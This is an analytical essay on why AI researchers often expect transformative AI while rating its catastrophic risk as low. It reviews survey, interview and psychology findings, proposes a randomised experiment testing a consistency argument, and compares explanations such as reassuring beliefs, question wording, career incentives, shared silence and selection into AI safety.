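A pure consistency argument shows people what follows from their existing beliefs about AI's power, without giving them new information about AI. None of the studies above tested such an argument by itself, and no other published study seems to have done so. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration combined it with facts, forecasts and social pressure. Soares presented a whole case for alarm. About half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but Gates had told them about an entire research field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the one randomised comparison of safety texts on AI experts. It found no significant effect, and the excerpt from Russell also supplied premises that some readers may never have considered.

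If new evidence makes an AI catastrophe look more likely, a reasonable person should raise her estimate of the risk. But if she learns only that her beliefs conflict, she may stop believing that AI will be transformative and keep her low estimate of the risk.

Suppose a researcher says in a survey that AI will probably transform society within 30 years and that the risks are negligible. A colleague asks her how both can be true. If she gave the forecast casually but bases her view of the risks on years of watching systems fail at simple tasks, she should drop the forecast rather than her view of the risks. She might explain that she only meant AI would be like the internet.

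She could also keep both beliefs and reconcile them with a third, such as that engineers will fix the problem in time. Gates's interviewees easily came up with such beliefs. If she has just thought of that third belief under pressure, she may become more confident that she is right to be calm, with little new evidence.

Any of these responses could be rational, but the first two would disappoint the person making the argument. A study that measured only risk estimates would also fail to detect them. If some people became more worried and others stopped expecting transformation, it would show only a small average rise in estimated risk.

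### Making people notice their own hypocrisy

Social psychologists have tested something similar with behavior. In 1994 Jeff Stone and colleagues published an experiment on *hypocrisy induction* with sexually active students. Some students recorded a speech urging younger people to use condoms, then recalled times they had not used them themselves. Others did only one of these things, or just read about the risks. Everyone could then buy condoms cheaply. In the group that did both, 83% bought some, compared with a third to a half in each of the other groups.

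Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the exact figures are imprecise, but later work supports the general result. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* combines 29 published and 9 unpublished studies, and concludes that the procedure makes people more likely to intend to change their behaviour and to actually change it. Including unpublished studies reduces bias, because researchers are less likely to publish failures.

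The reason it works is less certain. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel, and try to reduce, when they notice that their beliefs or actions conflict. Too few of the 38 studies measured discomfort to confirm this. In a larger replication project, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested a different dissonance procedure, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. People who felt free to refuse did not change their attitudes more than people who had little choice, contrary to what the theory predicts. This doesn't overturn the results on hypocrisy, but it is a reason not to rely on the theory to predict what AI researchers would do.

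The condom experiment also gave its participants few ways to escape the inconsistency. They had just endorsed a norm on camera, they couldn't change their past behaviour, and a cheap remedy was on the table in front of them. A researcher who expects transformative AI has not endorsed any norm, and nobody can offer her a quick remedy.

The method is much better suited to studying a later step, from wanting more safety research to doing something about it. An experimenter could recruit researchers who want society to prioritise such research more, and ask them to explain to new PhD students why it matters. The researchers would then list what they had done for it in the past year, and the experimenter would offer them a small, specific task, such as reviewing one safety paper. This would test whether noticing a gap between what they advocate and what they have done changes their behaviour,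 but not whether expecting powerful AI should make anyone afraid of it.

### A test that would answer the question

A direct test of the consistency argument would start by asking AI researchers to estimate the chance of transformative AI by some date, the chance of catastrophe by a later date if transformative AI arrives, and the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by that later date. It would also ask them how much priority safety research should get. The questions need to define terms such as "transformative" so that each term keeps the same meaning throughout.

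Half of the researchers, chosen at random, would answer the impact questions first, and the other half would answer the risk questions first. If people who had just forecast transformation gave higher risk estimates, thinking about the two subjects together would be enough to make people connect them, as it seems to have been for McGuire's students.

A week or two later, the experimenters would assign everyone at random to one of three groups:

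- The *consistency group* sees its own earlier answers side by side, with the arithmetic if they conflict, and a request to say how they fit together. It gets no new facts about AI.
- The *information group* reads recent evidence about AI's abilities and failures, in a text of about the same length, without seeing its earlier answers.
- The *control group* reads something unrelated to AI risk.

Everyone would then answer all the original questions again, and once more six months later. The control group would show how much opinions had changed anyway because of new models or news, which Gates's follow-up could not show. If risk estimates rose in the consistency group and forecasts of transformation did not change, the argument would have worked as its supporters hope. If the forecasts fell instead, the argument would have backfired. A drop in the estimated chance of catastrophe *given* transformative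 AI would suggest that people had found or made up a reason to worry less.

How many researchers would this take? A shift of 0.3 standard deviations seems a sensible target. The spread of answers in the AI Impacts surveys implies that this is roughly 7 percentage points, about as large as the average change on the night of the Harvard talk. By the rule of thumb for Field's experiment, each group needs about

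16 / 0.3² ≈ 178 people,

or around 540 in all. If 30% of them ignored the final survey, the experimenters would have to start with about 770. At the AI Impacts response rate of 15%, that means inviting a little over 5,000 researchers.

Enough AI researchers will take part in experiments to make such a test feasible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 178 AI researchers in one group and 179 in another. Participants imagined working at a company whose largest model they had come to believe was conscious. About 20% opposed the project in the basic version of the scenario, and 56% did when there were no safeguards. A consistency argument would probably have a smaller effect, because reacting to a hypothetical project is much easier than revising a belief about the future.

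A harder problem is that many people's answers may already fit together. If only a third of the consistency group had conflicting answers, the experimenters would be looking for an effect in about 60 people, and would need three times as many researchers to find it. They could save effort by giving everyone the first survey and then randomly assigning only the people whose answers conflict. They would first need a small pilot to estimate how many people that would be, because respondents in the public AI Impacts data gave no overall risk estimate to compare with a forecast and a conditional risk for the same dates.

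The wide range of catastrophe estimates, from far below 1% to above 50%, would also complicate the analysis. In an ordinary average, one person who moves from 20% to 40% outweighs a hundred who move from 0.1% to 0.2%, although all of them have doubled their estimates. The experimenters should therefore decide in advance to compare proportional changes as well as percentage points, and to treat answers of exactly zero separately.

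Finally, they should measure behavior. At the six-month survey, they could offer each researcher a choice of three short workshops, one of them on safety, and record who attends. Attendance would be a better measure than another question about intentions, because intentions predicted action poorly in Gates's follow-up.

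## Explanations for the mismatch compared

Nobody has run that experiment, so for now we can only compare explanations against existing surveys, interviews and personal accounts. Some address why researchers expect AI to transform society without fearing it much, and others address why researchers who see a danger don't work on it.

### Further beliefs that make calm coherent

Researchers' beliefs about AI's impact and its dangers may be consistent given their other beliefs. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes better than people at almost any cognitive task, but denies that extinction follows from that alone. It argues that any path to extinction would have to pass several checkpoints, where people would see that the danger had become more pressing. Someone who believes this can expect enormous change without worrying about extinction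 yet.

Researchers who do fear extinction may have other beliefs that justify their work. According to *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, some think their own research isn't risky. The post also lists the beliefs that AGI's benefits outweigh the risk of extinction, that advancing AI lowers global catastrophic risk overall by reducing other dangers, and that AGI would be worth it even if it killed everyone. Goedecke adds that an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it.

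A third belief can reconcile almost any two, so this explanation needs a test. If a belief keeps a researcher calm, she should have held it before anyone asked, and she should become less calm if she stops believing it.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, people who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to find the warnings overstated, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had detailed reasons for expecting no catastrophe. But most of Gates's interviewees had not thought about what the world would be like in 50 years, so some may have made up their objections on the spot. One popular reassurance, that developers will understand their systems well enough to catch mistakes, also fits badly with what researchers expect. Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers how likely it was that users in 2028 would be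 able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and only 20% put the chance above 50%.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, illustrates the second point. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understanding its argument. He still felt good about his work because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy many benefits before then. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him. In 2023 he estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution.

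This is one man's memory, but his forecast and his view of the danger changed together, as this explanation predicts.

### Questions that do not match

Some of the mismatch may come only from how surveys ask their questions. Small changes of wording moved the AI Impacts forecasts by decades, and extinction looks like a minor concern or a common one depending on whether a survey asks for a top worry or a probability. But wording doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because it remained when the same people answered matching questions. Michael and colleagues' survey asked whether a transformation and a catastrophe were each *plausible*, and at least half of the people who said yes to the first said no to the second.

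Carelessness explains a little more of the mismatch. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 people (7% of respondents) gave probabilities that fell as the time frame lengthened, such as a higher chance that AI could do something within 10 years than within 20. Grace's team removed these impossible answers as errors, but they suggest that a few per cent of respondents will look incoherent in any long survey because they misread a question.

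Researchers may also not put much weight on the probabilities they give in surveys. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* says machine learning researchers' public concern seems "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of them gave at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. One reader replied that this treats cautious scientists as people who share the author's picture of the world and act on it badly. A cautious scientist might write "10%" when a survey requires a number, but refuse to act on a number with so little evidence behind it.

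Bengio quotes an account of a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about a possible nuclear chain reaction, to which Fermi gave about a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. They disagreed about what to do with a 10% chance, which a survey that asked only for the probability would have missed.

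### Never having met the arguments

*Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article by a researcher with ten years in the field, attributes the mismatch to the field's history. By 2012, after several rounds of hype that came to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and had turned to specific tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, although many of the researchers didn't know the arguments themselves.

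If unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk is the main explanation, people who know them should be more worried, and hearing them should raise risk estimates. Newcomers at the Harvard talk did raise theirs. Among AI experts, though, knowing the safety terms was only weakly connected with concern. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates after weeks of study, and Bengio knew Russell's argument for several years before it changed what he did.

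The open letters of 2023 must also have introduced thousands of researchers to the arguments about AI risk, but the median risk estimates in the AI Impacts surveys stayed the same. Unfamiliarity better explains why many researchers had never considered the question than why they answer it as they do.

### Opinions formed separately

People may also hold two beliefs for years without ever comparing them. Converse found that many American voters had no settled opinion to compare. When interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Suppose a share s of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else in effect tosses a coin. Then

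s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20, so s = 30%.

Converse's data fit this picture rather well. People's first answers predicted their last answers, four years later, as well as their middle answers did, which would be odd if they were gradually changing their minds. Converse guessed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side twice, which by the same calculation implies that 80% of them have fixed opinions.

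AI researchers' beliefs about machine learning are probably consistent, like the political beliefs of members of Congress, but their beliefs about the next century are probably less consistent, like those of voters. Many of Gates's interviewees called the same argument both valid and invalid within an hour. Nobody has published a study in which researchers gave their risk estimates twice, a few months apart, although such a study would be cheap.

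People can hold firm opinions without having worked out how they connect. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, gave newspaper opinion pieces to 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other well-informed people. Each piece criticised government waste or interference in one area, such as rail subsidies or veterans' healthcare. The pieces shifted readers' opinions by an average of 0.22 standard deviations on their own subject, but only 0.01 on the other subjects. These readers' opinions fitted together better than the general public's, so the fit must have come from something other than applying a lesson from one subject to the next.

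Coppock and Green suspect that the pressure to be consistent comes from other people, who criticise politicians and their staff for inconsistency. To test whether such criticism makes people more consistent, they found members of the public who said, for example, that they wanted a smaller government but more spending on education. They pointed out the conflict to a random half, then asked everyone about five other kinds of spending. The answers ran from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). Among people who wanted a smaller government, the average was 0.32 for those who weren't told about the conflict and 0.14 for those who were. In a second sample, the averages were 0.23 and 0.08.

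Coppock and Green's study is the closest thing to a published test of a consistency argument, though it was not about AI. People became more consistent without learning any new facts. But the researchers measured only spending preferences afterwards, so they could not tell whether some people had instead stopped wanting a smaller government.

The result suggests that researchers' beliefs should be more coherent where colleagues regularly challenge them. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed discussed the subject at work, while the academics mostly did not, but nobody has measured which group's beliefs are more coherent.

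### Careers, pay and discomfort

The least flattering explanation is that researchers stay calm because they have too much to lose by worrying. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* imagines a journalist asking Alan, a manager at a technology company, about existential risk. AI is about to give Alan a better career than all his friends, his wife's dream house and his daughter's choice of university. He might persuade himself that the risk is small, or he might just keep quiet about it. Only persuading himself would be *motivated reasoning*, in which people find arguments more convincing when they want the conclusion to be true.

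A more specific theory is cognitive dissonance, the usual explanation of the hypocrisy experiments. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed it in 1957, thought people reduce the discomfort of a conflict in whichever way is easiest. A smoker who learns that smoking is deadly can quit, doubt the evidence, or tell herself that smoking keeps her thin. Similarly, an AI researcher who starts to fear AI can change jobs, decide the danger is exaggerated, or think about the diseases AI might cure.

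Bengio describes something like this in himself. He had built his identity around doing something useful, and he writes that he was "somehow looking the other way" from possible catastrophes. He thinks it is painful for researchers to consider that their work might be destructive, so they take comfort in reassuring arguments. But his own change of mind only partly supports this explanation, because a strongly motivated reasoner who lost one reassuring belief would have found another, while Bengio became alarmed within months.

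High pay should also make it easier for researchers to admit that their work is dangerous. In 1959 Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, the students who got $1 rated their enjoyment of the tasks at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, and those who got $20 rated it at −0.05. The usual interpretation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, so those students had no need to change their minds. By the same logic, an enormous salary gives a researcher a reason to do work she considers dangerous, whereas a badly paid postdoc has more need to believe that the work is harmless. Critics usually assume plain self-interest, which predicts instead that the best-paid researchers will be the most inclined to believe their work is harmless.

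*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the cynical version of the explanation based on high pay, in which engineers assume that somebody will build superintelligence and "might as well get rich before they die". It calls this an oversimplification that may contain a grain of truth. If this is true of anyone, the money has changed what they do without changing what they believe.

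The best evidence against self-interest as the main explanation is that well over a thousand AI company employees signed a public warning in 2026, even though they had more money at stake than almost anyone else in the field. In Field's interviews, academics more often had little concern, although they had much less to lose.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that these companies attracted people who already worried about AI. Some of the company researchers told Field that "deep believers" leave universities to join them. Suppose 40% of recruits are already worried, compared with 15% of academics, and working at the companies then leads a quarter of those worried recruits to stop worrying. 30% of company staff would still be worried, twice the share at universities.

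Academics have careers to protect too. One company researcher told Field that in a university "you can't talk about this", because people fear losing funding. Companies reward belief in AI's *impact*, whether or not they also reward belief in its dangers. Self-interest could therefore help explain why company staff expect so much from AI, but not why so many of them fear it.

### Silence about shared worries

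In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people in a group privately hold a view, but each thinks the others don't because nobody says so. For example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that Princeton students typically thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they themselves were. AI researchers could likewise be hiding a common fear from one another. The contrast between anonymous surveys and calm public discussion fits this explanation, as does the academics' fear of ridicule.

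The one direct test counts against the explanation that researchers hide their fear of catastrophe. In a survey, language researchers guessed, on average, almost exactly how many of their colleagues found an AI catastrophe plausible. The same survey did detect a hidden opinion on another subject. Of the respondents, 67% thought that most research in their own field was of dubious scientific value, but on average they underestimated that share by 19 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak in public. If fear of catastrophe had been just as widespread and just as hidden, the survey should have found it too.

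That survey is from 2022, and although the average guess was accurate, many individual guesses could have been wrong. Silence might also have affected how researchers acted more than what they believed. A researcher may know that a third of her colleagues are worried and still not want to be the first in her department to say so.

### Leaving safety to others

A researcher can think that AI safety matters and that other people are better placed to work on it, just as a doctor can care about epidemics without developing vaccines. Bengio was glad that some people studied safety and was "quite content" to continue with his own research. Many of Gates's interviewees thought that companies or governments were dealing with the problem.

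This becomes dangerous when everyone relies on everyone else. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard another student apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Yet five people who each have a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, give the victim a

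1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

chance that somebody does, almost the same as with one listener. Relying on others did little harm to the victim, because one helper is enough. Alignment research may need thousands of people, and then a fall from 85% to 31% would matter enormously.

If division of labour explains researchers' calm, they should think that enough people are working on safety. But most told AI Impacts that society should prioritise safety more. They might still think that someone else should do the extra work. This explanation therefore fits the gap between what researchers believe and what they do much better than the gap between their beliefs about AI's impact and its risks.

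Some researchers may not know where to start. Michael and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in their own field, where most people wanted more use of insights from other sciences but few were doing such work. They suggested that few researchers knew how to get useful results from it. Several of Gates's interviewees wanted a specific research question before they would consider working on alignment, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they were leaving the work to others.

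### Who goes into AI safety

One group clearly combines high expectations of AI with high concern about it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median estimates were a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

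Even in this group, expecting AGI sooner was only weakly linked to seeing more risk. The correlation between a person's AGI date and their risk estimate was −0.25, and with 59 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending fewer of their community's resources on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger one might expect them to prioritise. Of the 59, 43 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. These preferences are coherent if misalignment already gets a large share of resources. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032, however, leaned towards more work on misalignment.

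Selection into AI safety could by itself make the two beliefs coincide among safety researchers. If 20% of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI soon, 10% think it would be very dangerous, and the two beliefs are unrelated, about 20 people will hold both. If only those 20 move into AI safety, everyone in the field will expect AGI soon and think it would be very dangerous. About 180 of the remaining researchers will also expect AGI soon, but none of them will think it would be very dangerous. The beliefs would then seem to fit together within AI safety but not outside it, even though nobody had changed their mind or reasoned from one belief to the other.

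The real division is much less sharp, since many worried people do ordinary AI research. It is unclear whether the summit's attendees joined the field because of their beliefs or got the beliefs from the field. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then recommended memos promoting some of the priorities that the survey asked about. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

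Some evidence suggests that people become worried before they enter AI safety. Bengio became worried before he turned to safety. The people who came to the Harvard talk were already far more worried than most AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares attribute partly to who chose to attend. But Field's interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought as they did, and spending every day with worried colleagues may well make people more worried. Safety fellowships could help settle this by surveying all their applicants, then comparing those they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected two years later. The two groups would have started with similar beliefs, so any later difference would probably come from the field.

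### Which explanations can be true together

Some of these explanations can't be true of the same person at the same time. A researcher who has never compared her two beliefs can't be reconciling them with a third, and she can't feel dissonance about a conflict she hasn't noticed. She also can't leave a problem to others if she has never heard of it. But all of these explanations can be true of different researchers in the same field.

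Other explanations can be true at the same time. A researcher may choose a reassuring belief to stay calm, and the belief may still be correct. Fear of ridicule keeps people from discussing the arguments, so the arguments remain unfamiliar to their colleagues. Any part of the gap that comes from question wording needs no psychological explanation, so to that extent measurement competes with all the other explanations.

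Among people who have thought hard about AI risk, other beliefs they hold seem to explain most of the calm. For those who haven't, a better guess is that they formed their opinions about AI's impact and its dangers separately. Shared silence is the explanation with the weakest support.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further beliefs | Calm people hold a reassuring belief and worry if they lose it | Sceptics' detailed reasons; Bengio's change of mind | Some interviewees may have improvised |
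| Measurement | The gap closes when questions match | Large framing effects | Language researchers still split on two matching questions |
| Unfamiliarity | Concern rises with knowledge | Newcomers at the Harvard talk | Well-informed sceptics; flat estimates from 2022 to 2023 |
| Opinions formed separately | Answers are unstable, and pointing out conflicts makes them more consistent | Contradictory interview answers; the government spending experiment | Related beliefs about AI do go together |
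| Careers and discomfort | People whose careers depend on AI worry least | Bengio's account of looking away | Open alarm among company staff |
| Shared silence | Researchers underestimate their colleagues' worry | Academics' fear of ridicule | Accurate average guess about catastrophe |
| Division of labour | People value safety work but leave it to others | Gates's interviewees | Most researchers think safety gets too little priority |
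| Selection | The beliefs coincide more inside the safety field than outside it | The 2026 summit survey | Many worried people stay in ordinary AI research |
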